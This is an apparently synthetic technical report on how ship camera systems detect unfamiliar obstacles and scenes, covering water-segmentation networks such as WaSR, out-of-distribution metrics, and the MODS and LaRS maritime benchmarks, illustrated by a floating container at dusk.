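# Detecting unknown obstacles and unfamiliar scenes with ship cameras

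## Why a ship's camera system meets things it was not trained on

Many ships now carry cameras whose images go to software as well as to people. On an autonomous vessel, the software finds other craft, buoys and shoreline and passes their positions to the system that steers. On a remotely supervised vessel, it does the same while a person in a remote operations centre ashore watches and can take over. Cameras are cheap and record fine detail, and other sensors fill some of the gaps. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) explains that radar reaches further and copes better with bad weather, but has coarser resolution, and that the automatic identification system (AIS) picks up only vessels that broadcast their own position. AIS therefore cannot detect drifting debris.

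Camera software learns from thousands of example images that developers collect. People mark the objects in them, and a training program adjusts a neural network until its output matches the marks. An object or image unlike those examples is out-of-distribution (OOD). A ship will eventually encounter one, and a person or a system has to notice. Today this is usually the job of an operator who watches one vessel, but companies want each operator to supervise several. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites a controlled study in which operators did worse with three vessels than with one. If people are to watch less closely, the ship needs a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether the perception system can be trusted on the current input.

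### What a detector reports and what it leaves out

An object detector takes in an image and outputs a list of boxes around parts of it, each with a class name from a fixed set and a confidence between 0 and 1. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) describes how detectors produce this list. The network generates many candidate boxes, usually about a thousand, with scores for the classes. A cutoff removes the low-scoring candidates, and most designs then delete duplicate boxes on the same object. Developers usually choose the cutoff that gives the best accuracy on the classes the detector learned to name, without taking unknown objects into account.

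Datasets for training ship cameras label few classes of object. *A comprehensive review of datasets and deep learning techniques for vision* (Trinh, Mercelis and Anwar, 2024) lists 17 object-detection datasets for unmanned surface vessels, with between 1 and 14 classes each. Fourteen of the 17 come from a single country. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (Becktor, Schöller and colleagues, 2023) defines seven classes for the GreenHopper, a small Danish ferry meant to cross the Limfjord autonomously. None of them fits a tree trunk: the classes are red buoys, green buoys, people and kayaks, commercial vessels, leisure craft, sailing boats with the sail up, and sailing boats with the sail down.

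What happens to the tree trunk depends on the arithmetic. Many networks finish with a softmax, a formula that turns raw scores into shares that add up to one. If f_k is the raw score for class k, its share is

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

where the sum runs over the classes on the list. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 for vessel, buoy and person become 94% for vessel and 6% for the other two together. If the list holds only known classes, all of the probability goes to known names, whatever is in the picture. Miller and colleagues make this point in *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017): a network built for a closed list has to pick one of its labels, and it often gives an unknown object the wrong one with high confidence. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) has a simple example, a zebra that comes out as "horse".

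Many detectors add a background class, but this mostly doesn't help with unfamiliar objects. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (2021) explains that the class consists of the surfaces, scenery and unmarked objects that the detector learned to ignore during training. The detector also treats unfamiliar objects that resemble these as background. Other detectors score every class separately, so an unfamiliar object can fall below the cutoff for all of them. In both cases, the output looks the same because it has no box for the object.

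Detectors seem to miss unknown objects more often than they mislabel them, at least on land. Montoya and colleagues took detectors trained on everyday or road images, added methods for flagging unknown objects, and tested them on photographs of things outside the known classes. The methods correctly flagged about 14% of the new objects that resembled known ones. For the least similar objects, most methods flagged about 3% and the better ones 9%. The detectors missed most of the rest, though they were most likely to mislabel an object as a known class when it resembled that class.

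Evidence from boats is similar but less exact. *1st Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2023* (Kiefer, Kristan and colleagues, 2022) reports on a contest that used images from a small boat in Slovenian coastal waters. Entrants had to draw boxes around vessels, people and any other object in the water. All the methods missed mooring posts, however large the posts appeared, though the organisers judged this from example images and give no miss rate. They suspect that the general photo collections on which teams trained their detectors contain too few mooring posts. According to *Learning Maritime Obstacle Detection from Weak Annotations by Scaffolding* (2021), detectors built specifically for ships do not address debris, swimmers, piers or mooring posts at all.

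Misnaming an object is often less serious at sea than missing it. If the detector labels a floating object "leisure craft", the ferry can still steer round it, although its planner may calculate a route that relies on the "craft" giving way. If the detector misses the object, the planner has no obstacle to route the ferry around.

### New objects, new scenes, and both at once

A new object can turn up in a familiar scene. For example, a shipping container might be adrift on a clear afternoon in the same fjord where the developers took their training images. The water, light and shoreline would all match those images, so only the container would be unfamiliar. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a benchmark of road scenes, uses the word "anomaly" only for objects like this, which fit none of the training classes, so a car in an unusual colour does not count.

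Familiar objects, such as buoys and sailing boats, can also appear in an unfamiliar scene because of fog, darkness, a new harbour or a different camera. This is called domain shift, and it does not always make detection worse. *Learning with Weak Annotations for Robust Maritime Obstacle Detection* (2022) trained a network only on images of open coastal water, then ran it on photographs of rivers and narrow canals with other water colours and at other times of day. The paper gives no error rates for these photographs, but in the examples it shows, the network still separated obstacles from water well. A monitor that raises an alarm at every unfamiliar scene will therefore sometimes do so when the detector is working well.

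Few measurements exist, even on land, of how well cameras detect unknown obstacles in unfamiliar scenes. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* includes 85 extra images of road obstacles at night and in extreme weather such as snowstorms, but leaves them out of its numerical tests because the domain shift is so large.

These cases are not always distinct. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* points out that there is no sharp line between cars, vans and rickshaws. A boat on fire, one of Christensen and colleagues' examples, belongs to a known class but is in a state that the training images probably never showed. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* therefore has a second task that counts any object on the road as an obstacle, regardless of class. Water segmentation, which labels each pixel as water, sky or obstacle, applies the same idea at sea.

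This report uses one example for all the methods. A small ferry whose detector was trained on the seven classes above is crossing at dusk, and a half-submerged container is floating ahead. The container is new to the detector, and if the training images are mostly daytime ones, the scene is too.

Such containers are real but rare. The World Shipping Council (2026) estimates that ships lost 1,478 of the roughly 280 million containers they carried in 2025, including 640 lost with a single ship. Some fall overboard close to shore. The refrigerated-cargo ship Baltic Klipper lost 16 in the Solent, off the south coast of England, and British investigators blamed the crew (The Maritime Executive, *MAIB*).

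"Container" can be added to the detector's list of known classes, but a tree trunk would still be an unknown object. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) describes drones that find and track floating containers with an ordinary detector, so far only in simulation.

### Why the sea is a hard place to notice anything

Water moves, whereas a road surface mostly stays still. Foam, wakes and reflections keep producing patches that look different from the water around them, just as an unknown obstacle does. In *Temporal Context for Robust Maritime Obstacle Detection*, Žust and Kristan (2022) write that widely used methods mistake reflections and sun glitter for obstacles so often that the methods are effectively impractical for navigation.

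Detection also gets worse with distance. In the Slovenian contest, the winning detector had an F1 score of 0.97 within 15 metres of the boat and 0.40 over the whole image. F1 combines the share of objects found with the share of boxes that are right, and a perfect score is 1. Both scores ignore class names. A ferry at 8 knots covers 15 metres in under four seconds.

Dusk also reduces contrast. Liu and colleagues give the standard model of a dim image, in which each pixel's recorded brightness is the surface's reflectance multiplied by the light falling on it. When the light halves, the difference in brightness between a container and the water also halves, but much of the camera's electronic noise remains.

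The remaining problem is that hazards few people photograph are missing from test images as well as training images. Christensen and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that they knew of no other work on anomalies in a ship's own camera perception, a slight overstatement because Becktor and colleagues had tested novelty scores on a classifier of ship images two years earlier. But the outlier collections they describe contain textures, house numbers and general scenes, which look little like a container in the water.

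### What each family of methods would have to notice

Water segmentation can detect a floating container ahead of a ferry without identifying it as a container, as long as it labels those pixels as something other than water. This is harder at dusk, when the container's low, dark edge can look much like the shaded side of a wave.

A novelty score rises as an object looks less like the training data. This catches the container only if the container looks very different from all seven classes. Many such scores work only on boxes that the detector has already produced, so an object the detector misses gets no score.

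Uncertainty estimates measure how much a detector's output varies, for example by running the network several times with small random changes. If the label switches between "commercial vessel" and "leisure craft", that variation is a warning. But if every run misses a floating container, the output doesn't vary there, so there is no warning.

A whole-image monitor compares each frame with nominal data, meaning images from ordinary operation. If those images came from daytime crossings, the monitor would probably react to the dusk but not to the container, which fills too little of the frame to change a summary of the whole image. An operator who gets this alarm knows that conditions are unusual but still has to find out what is in the water.

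### From image to alarm to action

Whichever method runs, the same chain follows:

image → score → threshold → alarm → ship's response

The method turns the image into a number and raises an alarm if the number is higher than a threshold that the developers fixed beforehand, often using nominal data. The ship must then respond, for example by slowing down, holding its position or calling the operator. Christensen and colleagues tried this full sequence in a harbour. Their system raised an alert and made a short, cautious manoeuvre, which a human could override at once with a joystick.

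Initial experiments on highly automated inland vessels suggest that a person may need more than 20 seconds to take control, even in simple situations. At 8 knots the ferry travels about 80 metres in 20 seconds, so a useful alarm has to come while the container is still small in the image. A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but also more false ones.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose that someone tests the ferry's monitor on 20 images with a container in view and 200 ordinary images. The numbers here are invented.

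| Alarm if score is above | Container images with an alarm (of 20) | True positive rate | Ordinary images with an alarm (of 200) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 40% | 2 | 1% |
| 0.6 | 14 | 70% | 10 | 5% |
| 0.4 | 19 | 95% | 30 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 100% | 90 | 45% |

The true positive rate is the share of container images that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary images that do. Both depend on the threshold, so papers tend to report summaries.

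AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. Joining the points in the table gives an area of about 0.95, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen container image scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one.

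FPR95 instead uses a single, demanding threshold. It is the false positive rate when the monitor catches 95% of the target class, which is 15% in the table. At ten images a second, this monitor would produce more than one false alarm every second despite its high AUROC of 0.95, unless the software combined frames. Alarms per hour are therefore a more useful measure for a crew.

FPR95 is easy to misread because papers differ on which class counts as positive. In the table, the new object is positive, as it is in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018). *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) treats the ordinary images as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of new images that pass as ordinary when the monitor accepts 95% of the ordinary ones. For the monitor in the table,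 this requires a threshold of 0.6, at which 6 of the 20 container images pass as ordinary. Its FPR95 under this definition is 30%, while its AUROC is still 0.95.

Becktor and colleagues found that studies citing one another switch between counting ordinary images as positive and counting outliers as positive, without saying so. Becktor and colleagues report results both ways. On their ship images, one established method scored 32% with ordinary images as positive and 44% with outliers as positive, and its AUROC was about 90%. Papers still differ on this. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), for example, counts ordinary images as positive.

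Under either convention, an object that never gets a score is not counted. In one widely used test of detectors, Montoya and colleagues found no detections in up to 59% of the images that were supposed to contain unknown objects, so the published AUROC and FPR95 figures were based on the remaining 40% or so. They recommend also reporting unknown recall, the number of unknown objects correctly flagged divided by the number labelled in the test images, which counts a container without a bounding box as a miss.

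## Segmenting the water surface to find anything that is not water

Water segmentation sorts pixels into water, sky and obstacle, so it can detect a floating container without a class for containers. Žust and Kristan call this anomaly segmentation because everything but water can be an obstacle. The method also covers piers and shorelines, which lack a compact outline that a bounding box could enclose.

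Most camera-based obstacle detection for small unmanned boats now segments the water surface, according to *LaRS* (Žust, Perš and Kristan, 2023), which presents a collection of labelled images from lakes, rivers and seas. The evidence also comes mainly from these boats. Researchers record real images on the water and run the networks on them later, usually ashore, so the results show how accurately the networks label images, not how a ship behaved.

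### From an image to a list of obstacles

The reference design is WaSR, the water-obstacle separation and refinement network, which Bovcon and Kristan (2020), in *A water-obstacle separation and refinement network for unmanned surface vehicles*, built for small boats in coastal waters. Newer networks beat it, but the steps are much the same:

1. Software shrinks the camera image to 512 × 384 pixels.
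2. The network gives each pixel three shares, for water, sky and obstacle, that add up to one. The pixel takes the label with the largest share.
3. Software groups neighbouring water pixels and keeps the largest group. This is the navigable water. Its upper edge, the water edge, follows the shoreline, a pier or the horizon.
4. Inside the navigable water, software collects each connected patch of obstacle pixels, draws a box around it and adds it to the obstacle list.

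The route planner can use the list, the map of navigable water, or both. An obstacle that touches the shoreline in the image is not listed separately, but the water edge dips around it. Bovcon and Kristan also ignored patches smaller than 5 × 5 pixels in area, which they considered harmless at this resolution.

Some labelling errors matter much more than others. *Learning with Weak Annotations for Robust Maritime Obstacle Detection* points out that a few wrong pixels on the edge of a boat will not cause a collision, and that the boundary between a hillside and the sky does not need to be accurate. But a patch of water labelled as an obstacle can make a vessel stop unnecessarily.

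### Inside WaSR

The first half of the network, the encoder, turns the image into a coarser grid. At each position it stores a list of numbers, called features, that describe the colours, textures and shapes nearby. WaSR's encoder is ResNet-101, a standard network already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs. Some of its filters have gaps between the points they sample, so they cover a wider area with little extra computation. The wider area helps because a dark streak could be a floating log or the reflection of a mast, and the surroundings can show which.

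The decoder increases the resolution in several stages. At each stage, it merges the coarse features with finer ones from earlier in the encoder, and learned weights strengthen some features and weaken others. The decoder outputs a grid of 128 × 96 cells, a quarter of the input's width and height, which the software then enlarges to the input's size.

A small boat rolls and pitches, so the horizon moves in the frame. WaSR therefore measures the boat's tilt with an inertial measurement unit (IMU) and uses it to calculate where the horizon should be. It then makes a mask with 1 for every pixel below that line and 0 for every pixel above it. The decoder takes in this mask at several stages as an extra feature that indicates where water is likely. Teršek, Žust and Kristan (2023), in *eWaSR*, later inspected the learned weights and found that WaSR relied more on the mask when the horizon was hard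 to see.

The most distinctive part of WaSR is how it learns. Training adjusts a network to make a number called the loss as small as possible. One part of WaSR's loss scores the labels, with extra weight on difficult pixels, because the many easy pixels of blue water and sky would otherwise dominate. Another part keeps the network's internal weights small. Bovcon and Kristan added a third, the water-obstacle separation loss, which acts on the features at the end of the encoder, before the network has labelled anything. Rearranged slightly, it is

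L_ws = (1/N_C) Σ_c [ (1/N_W) Σ_{i in W} (x_i^c − μ^c)² ] / [ (1/N_O) Σ_{i in O} (x_i^c − μ^c)² ]

W and O are the sets of water and obstacle pixels, and N_W and N_O are their counts. The value of feature c at pixel i is x_i^c, its average over the water pixels is μ^c, and N_C is the number of features. The numerator measures how much the water pixels vary around their average, and the denominator measures how far the obstacle pixels lie from that same average.

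Suppose that, for one feature, the water pixels have a mean squared distance of 0.01 from their average, and a boat's pixels lie 2 away from that average. The ratio is 0.01 / 4, or 0.0025. If the boat's pixels lay only 0.2 away, the ratio would be 0.25, a hundred times worse. To reduce the loss, the encoder has to give ripples, glitter and mirrored trees nearly the same features as plain water and give obstacles different ones, but the obstacles do not have to resemble one another.

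Bovcon and Kristan trained WaSR on 1,325 images that a small boat had recorded over two years. They then tested it on 28 other recorded sequences, with and without its two main additions:

| Version | Obstacles found (of 6,317) | Obstacles missed | False obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaSR | 6,166 | 151 | 679 |
| Without the separation loss | 4,149 | 2,168 | 710 |
| Without the IMU mask | 5,943 | 374 | 296 |

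Without the separation loss, the network missed 34% of obstacles instead of 2%. False obstacles hardly changed, although Bovcon and Kristan present the loss partly as a way to reduce them. The IMU mask made the water edge more accurate and more than halved the misses, but it also more than doubled the false obstacles. The combined score was slightly better without the mask (94.7 against 93.7). For a ferry operator worried about unfamiliar obstacles, fewer misses probably matter more, but someone has to deal with the extra alarms.

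### Reflections, wakes and glitter

A moored boat's reflection has the same colours and edges as the boat, so in a single image it can look just like a second boat. Sun glitter appears as small bright spots with sharp outlines, and a wake appears as a pale ridge with a distinct edge. All three lie inside the water region, where the software looks for obstacles.

In *Impact of Surface Reflections in Maritime Obstacle Detection*, Yalcin and Ekenel (2024) collected 152 photographs of boats, made copies with the reflections painted out by software, and ran eight box detectors on both sets. The seven older, convolutional detectors all improved on the edited images, by 1.2 to 9.6 points of average precision, a standard accuracy score out of 100. One of them still produced 6,958 false boxes, down from 7,571, counting even its least confident boxes, so most of its false boxes had some other cause.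 The eighth detector scored slightly lower on the edited images, perhaps because the editing stretched some boats downwards, though its false boxes still fell by 12%.

Those tests used box detectors and edited photographs, but segmentation also does worse in reflective scenes. Yalcin and Ekenel cite a contest in which the F1 score fell from 80% in moderately reflective scenes to below 40% in highly reflective ones.

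They also propose a filter for box detectors. It adds up the confidence of all the boxes covering each pixel, then slides each box upwards. If the total confidence rises, the box was probably a reflection of something above it. The filter removed 35% of the false boxes and lost under 2% of the correct ones, mostly in crowded places such as marinas. It could be riskier with unknown obstacles, because a low object floating in front of a moored boat also sits below something that the detector detects with more confidence, so the filter could remove it as a reflection.

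To avoid mistaking water for obstacles, WaSR uses the separation loss and training images in which software had warped only the water. It still marked part of a wake as an obstacle in one of Bovcon and Kristan's examples. Every version that Teršek and colleagues compared visually produced false obstacles on wakes and glare.

Žust and Kristan's WaSR-T uses earlier frames to help distinguish reflections from real objects. Moving water bends and breaks up a reflection from one frame to the next, whereas a real object keeps its shape. WaSR-T stacks the encoder's features for the current frame with those for the previous five. A learned filter then processes each 3×3 neighbourhood across all six frames to capture how its texture changes. The decoder receives the result along with the current frame's features. WaSR-T keeps old features in memory and so encodes each frame only once, which lets it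 run at about 10 frames a second, compared with 15 for WaSR. Žust and Kristan dropped the IMU mask because it no longer helped.

They also added 153 training images with difficult reflections, glitter and low light. The table gives the number of false obstacles on recordings from a small boat, with those within 15 metres in brackets:

| Training images | Current frame only | Current frame and five earlier ones |
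|---|---|---|
| Original 1,325 | 2,625 (561) | 2,273 (655) |
| With the 153 difficult scenes | 2,492 (629) | 1,540 (261) |

Each change alone had little effect overall and made results worse close to the boat. Together they cut false obstacles by 41% overall and 53% within 15 metres, while the network still found nearly the same number of real obstacles. Apparently the network needs enough examples of difficult reflections to learn how they move. Using just one earlier frame gave most of the benefit.

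WaSR-T still fails when the water is completely calm, because the reflection then stays as steady as the object. It also misses thin objects and small objects hidden in reflections.

Liu and colleagues describe other designs that use different cues. Some networks learn to draw the water's boundary as a separate task, others use a pixel's height in the image to tell sky from water, and some designs use filters that favour stable structures over fast-changing texture. They also describe adding lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Water absorbs most of the laser light or reflects it away from the sensor, so the returns come mainly from solid things, and a pier's reflection in the water produces few or none. Lidar should also help detect a container if enough of it is above the surface.

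### Cheaper labels and smaller computers

Labelling every pixel of one image takes a person about 20 minutes. *Learning with Weak Annotations for Robust Maritime Obstacle Detection* cuts this to about one minute with a training method called the scaffolding learning regime (SLR). The annotator draws a line along the water edge and a box around each obstacle in the water, and the IMU supplies the horizon.

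SLR first labels the pixels whose class is certain. It rules out water above the water edge and sky below it, so anything below the edge and outside every box must be water. A thin strip just above the edge must be shore or pier, so it counts as obstacle. The remaining pixels, such as those inside the boxes, stay unlabeled. The network trains on the labeled pixels, with some extra guidance from the shape of the boxes.

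Next, SLR averages the network's features separately for water, sky, shore and each boxed obstacle. It fills in the blank pixels according to which average they resemble most, then trains the network again on the completed labels.

WaSR trained this way did better than WaSR trained on the full hand-made labels. Within 15 metres of the boat, the share of reported obstacles that were real rose from 82% to 92%, and the share of real obstacles it found stayed at 96%. The researchers suspect that boxes and water edges capture the information needed for navigation better than pixel-perfect outlines do. However, the method is weak at detecting unusual objects. If an annotator overlooks a low, dark log, SLR treats its pixels as definitely water, and the network learns to ignore logs.

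eWaSR addresses a different obstacle to practical use, the size of the computer. WaSR does not fit in the memory of the OAK-D, a smart camera that draws about 7.5 watts. Teršek and colleagues replaced the encoder with ResNet-18, which has about a quarter of the parameters and needs roughly an eighteenth of the arithmetic. That change alone cost less than one point of F1 overall but about ten points within 15 metres. They recovered nearly all of it by combining features from several depths of the small encoder and simplifying the decoder. eWaSR runs on the camera at 5.5 frames a second, and its F1 score is about half a point below WaSR's. One of its remaining faults bears directly on containers: it struggles with large uniform surfaces, such as the flat sides of boats.

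### Designs of 2025 and 2026

General-purpose networks now outperform the maritime ones. Žust and colleagues found that two networks designed for other kinds of scenes clearly beat WaSR and WaSR-T on their more varied images, though the two networks processed only four to six frames a second on a powerful graphics card. *MULTIAQUA* (2025), which presents a dataset of camera, thermal and lidar recordings, reaches the same conclusion about current general methods.

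Many leading entries in recent contests combine Mask2Former with an encoder trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, such as DINOv2 or its successor DINOv3. Mask2Former proposes whole regions and labels each one instead of deciding pixel by pixel. Kiefer, Žust and colleagues (2025) report in *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025* that the winner, WaterFormer, used this design. It was also trained with the obstacle class split into static obstacles, such as piers, and dynamic ones, such as boats, which were merged again afterwards. The organisers think this split probably explains much of its success.

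*4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which networks also had to separate individual obstacles and name their type. The winner, which used a DINOv3 encoder, outperformed a specialised maritime network in heavy reflections and at night, but was worse at picking out individual objects in the water, especially small ones. Broad pretraining seems to help more with odd-looking water than with small obstacles.

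Few of these large networks suit a small boat. WaterFormer processes only 1.7 images a second on a high-end graphics card. For the contest's embedded track, the organisers' server rounded the numbers in each submitted network to 8-bit integers before running it on a low-power device. One team chose PIDNet-S, a simple convolutional network, after finding that this rounding cut the pixel accuracy score by 67% to 82% in two more elaborate designs.

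The 2025 winner of that track, RSOS-Net, compares each spot with its wider surroundings to tell disturbed water from real obstacles. Its precision was about 18 points higher than that of a version of eWaSR, but it found slightly fewer obstacles.

DSOS-Net, which won the track in 2026, shows how much the weighting of errors in training affects the balance between missed obstacles and false ones. Its developer first trained the network with errors on obstacle pixels counting three times as much as errors on water or sky. It then found 78% of the obstacles in the water, and 57% of the obstacles it reported were real. After another 20 passes through the training images with equal weights, it found 70%, and 63% of those it reported were real. The second version won because its combined score was higher, at 61.9 instead of 61.5, but a ferry operator might well prefer the first because it missed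 fewer obstacles.

### Is it really class-agnostic?

Class-agnostic detection means finding an obstacle without having to name it. Segmentation networks do this by giving a swan and a pier the same label. Teršek and colleagues make the stronger claim that these networks excel at detecting kinds of obstacles absent from their training data.

There is good reason to expect the networks to detect some kinds of obstacle that were absent from training. The separation loss requires only that obstacles differ from water. Most solid objects interrupt the wave pattern and have firmer edges than the water around them, so a network that has learned these differences from boats and buoys could apply them to a floating refrigerator. But the accuracy figures for WaSR, WaSR-T and eWaSR combine all obstacles, so they do not show how often the networks miss unfamiliar kinds.

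The networks learn water, sky and obstacle from labelled examples and give each pixel the class that scores highest. A pure anomaly detector would instead learn what water looks like and flag everything else. In these networks, a pixel that fits water poorly is still labelled water if it fits the other two classes even worse. They learn what an obstacle looks like from the training images, which for WaSR contained things like ships, buoys, swimmers, seagulls and piers.

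The separation loss doesn't remove this dependence, because it can only act on obstacles in the training images. For each feature, it also pushes an obstacle pixel away from the water average in proportion to the pixel's distance from that average, so an object that closely resembles water gets almost no push. The part of the loss that scores labels has to make up for this by concentrating on difficult pixels.

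WaSR seems to detect obstacles better in scenes like those it was trained on. *Learning with Weak Annotations for Robust Maritime Obstacle Detection* tested it without retraining on videos from Singapore, mostly filmed from the shore. It found 67% of the labelled objects, or 72% when trained with SLR. After further training on Singapore images, the SLR version found 90%. The Singapore collection focuses on ships, so the network was missing a familiar kind of object when the place and viewpoint changed. This is domain shift rather than novelty in the object itself, but it shows that the network's ability to separate water from everything else depends on the examples it learned from.

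The other result comes from the 2026 contest, where the PIDNet-S team found that most of the obstacles missed by an earlier version were small or of rare types, in unusual light. If segmentation worked equally well on every kind of object, rare types should not stand out among the misses, although small size and bad light could explain part of the pattern. The team treated the problem as a shortage of examples, cutting about 30,000 obstacles out of other maritime datasets and pasting them onto the water in its training images. WaterFormer's gain from splitting the obstacle class also suggests, more weakly, that learning something about what an obstacle is helps the network find it.

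On this evidence, segmentation probably catches many more unknown obstacles than a detector with seven classes. It has a good chance of catching one that looks like a boat or a pier, but it may miss one that looks like water.

### The container, pixel by pixel

The ferry runs WaSR on images from a camera with an assumed 60-degree field of view. If 6 metres of the half-submerged container's length shows, rising half a metre above the surface, the visible part is 33 pixels wide and 3 pixels high in the shrunken image at 80 metres, which is about 20 seconds away at 8 knots.

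The decoder's grid is even coarser, with each cell covering 4 × 4 pixels. The container is about eight cells wide and less than one cell high, and every cell that contains part of it also contains water. The IMU mask cannot separate the container's dark side from the shaded face of a wave, because both lie below the horizon.

Suppose that the raw scores in one of these cells are 1.0 for water, 0.6 for obstacle and −2.0 for sky. The softmax formula turns them into 58%, 39% and 3%, and the cell becomes water. (The scores are invented, but a close call like this is plausible for an object that the network has never seen.) What reaches the planner depends on how many of the eight cells go the other way:

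- If none does, the navigable water runs straight across the container and the obstacle list is empty.
- If one does, the patch covers about 16 pixels. Software that copies Bovcon and Kristan's 25-pixel minimum deletes it.
- If two neighbouring cells do, the patch survives, but the list shows an object about 1.4 metres wide instead of 6.

Detection becomes more likely as the ferry approaches. At 40 metres the container is 66 pixels wide and between 5 and 6 high, but the ferry is only about ten seconds away. WaSR-T uses earlier frames to distinguish real objects, which keep their appearance, from reflections, which break up. Those frames may or may not help here, because waves washing over a low container could make it look more like a reflection.

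In the first case, the software also discards the 39% when it picks the winning label. The planner receives the same empty list it would get for open water.

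## What segmentation benchmarks show about small and unfamiliar obstacles

Researchers measure how often a network finds an object like the container by running it on images in which people have marked every obstacle and counting how many it finds. Most published counts for water segmentation come from MODS and LaRS, two collections of real images taken mostly from boats.

### MODS: one boat on one coast

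For *MODS*, Bovcon, Muhovič and colleagues (2021) steered a small boat through two areas of Slovenian coastal water on eight voyages and kept 80,828 images. Annotators took every tenth image, drew a total of 63,579 boxes around obstacles in the water, and labelled each obstacle as a vessel, a person or "other". They also traced the line where piers and shore meet the water. These are the images used in the contest where every box detector missed the mooring posts.

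MODS scores whole obstacles instead of pixels. An obstacle counts as found if the network labels enough of the pixels in its box as obstacle. For small objects, enough means half the box. A larger object may leave much of its box empty, as a sailing boat does around its mast, so the requirement there is half of the object's own estimated area. A patch of obstacle pixels on open water that matches no box counts as a false obstacle. Three scores follow from the counts:

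precision = found / (found + false)

recall = found / (found + missed)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Bovcon and colleagues report the scores for the whole image and separately for a danger zone within 15 metres of the boat. Their boat, at 1.5 metres a second, covers that distance in ten seconds. The ferry is much faster, so the danger-zone scores cover obstacles it would hit almost at once.

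Of the 16 methods compared, WaSR had the highest F1, 91.4%. It found 87.5% of the obstacles and produced 2.6 false detections per hundred images. At the camera's ten images a second, that is about one every four seconds, although a single persistent reflection could account for many of them in a row. ENet, a much smaller network, found 96.3% of the obstacles but produced 42 false detections per hundred images, which would keep interrupting the voyage. The better networks placed about 97% of the water edge correctly. When the methods misplaced the edge, 90.5% of the errors were in the dangerous direction, mistaking part of the pier or shore for water.

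Close to the boat, the networks differ more in how often they report false obstacles than in how often they miss real ones. In the 2023 contest, Kiefer and colleagues found that the leading networks all had a recall of 94% to 96% inside the danger zone, while their precision ranged from 78% to 90%. Glitter, foam and reflections are most common in that zone.

The training and test images for MODS came from the same boat, though from different periods. Networks that achieved F1 scores above 90% therefore did so in fairly familiar surroundings.

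### LaRS: lakes, rivers and seas

Žust and colleagues built LaRS to cover more places and more kinds of obstacle. It has 4,006 labelled images, each with the nine frames that came before it. About a third come from WaSR's old training set, another third from new recordings, and 897 from public videos found with searches such as "canal tour" and "polar kayaking". They also picked images in which an existing network missed obstacles or labelled reflections as obstacles, so LaRS is probably harder than typical scenes on the water.

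Annotators outlined each obstacle in the water and gave it one of eight categories: boat, row boat, paddle board, buoy, swimmer, animal, float or other. They also tagged each image from a list of 19 scene attributes, such as rain, strong reflections or a dirty lens. The test set is 30% of the images, and its labels stay on a server that scores the predictions researchers upload. An obstacle counts as found if the network labels more than 70% of its pixels as obstacle.

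The 2023 paper compared 27 networks. Nineteen only sort pixels into water, sky and obstacle. The other eight are panoptic, meaning they also separate and classify individual objects. KNet, a general-purpose network, did best, with an F1 of 73.4%. It missed one obstacle in five, and about a third of the obstacles it reported did not exist. WaSR scored 61.6% even after training on LaRS, compared with 91.4% on MODS. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the benchmarks use different rules for counting an obstacle as found, but much of the drop must come from the harder images in LaRS.

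### Why a network can score 97% and miss three buoys in ten

KNet also scored 97.2% on mean intersection over union (mIoU), the usual measure of segmentation. For each class, it compares the pixels P that the network gives to the class with the pixels G that the annotators gave to it:

IoU = (pixels in both P and G) / (pixels in P or G or both)

The mean over water, sky and obstacle is the mIoU. It is usually somewhat lower than the share of pixels with the right label.

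In an invented image of one million pixels, half are water, a quarter are sky and a quarter are obstacle, nearly all of it shoreline. Ten buoys of 200 pixels each float on the water. The network misses three of them. It also labels three 200-pixel reflections and a strip of 10,000 sky pixels above a hillside as obstacle.

| Class | Pixels in both | Pixels in either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 499,400 | 500,600 | 99.8% |
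| Sky | 240,000 | 250,000 | 96.0% |
| Obstacle | 249,400 | 260,600 | 95.7% |

The mIoU is 97.2%, the same as KNet's, and 98.9% of the pixels have the right label. But with seven buoys found, three missed and three false obstacles, precision, recall and F1 are all 70%. The harmless error in the strip above the hillside lowers the mIoU by 2.6 points, while all six errors on the water together lower it by a quarter of a point. The ferry's container measures 33 by 3 pixels in WaSR's input image, or 0.05% of the frame, so missing it would barely change the mIoU.

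F1 also has a loophole, which Kiefer and colleagues describe in their report on the 2025 contest. A network that labels the entire image as obstacle finds every obstacle and produces only one huge false patch. In the invented image, its F1 would be 95%. The organisers therefore rank entries by F1 multiplied by mIoU, which falls to about 8% for such a network.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

The Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) contests moved from MODS to LaRS with *The 2nd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2024* (2023), and the LaRS test images have stayed the same since. The table gives percentages. The last two networks in the table had to run on a low-power device at at least 30 images a second.

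| Network | Where it appeared | Precision | Recall | F1 | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaSR | 2023 paper | 59.9 | 63.4 | 61.6 | 96.6 |
| KNet | 2023 paper, best | 67.6 | 80.4 | 73.4 | 97.2 |
| SWIM | 2024 contest, winner | 76.9 | 83.0 | 79.9 | 97.8 |
| WaterFormer | 2025 contest, winner | 81.6 | 88.0 | 84.7 | 98.3 |
| RSOS-Net | 2025 contest, low-power winner | 66.4 | 67.9 | 67.1 | 95.7 |
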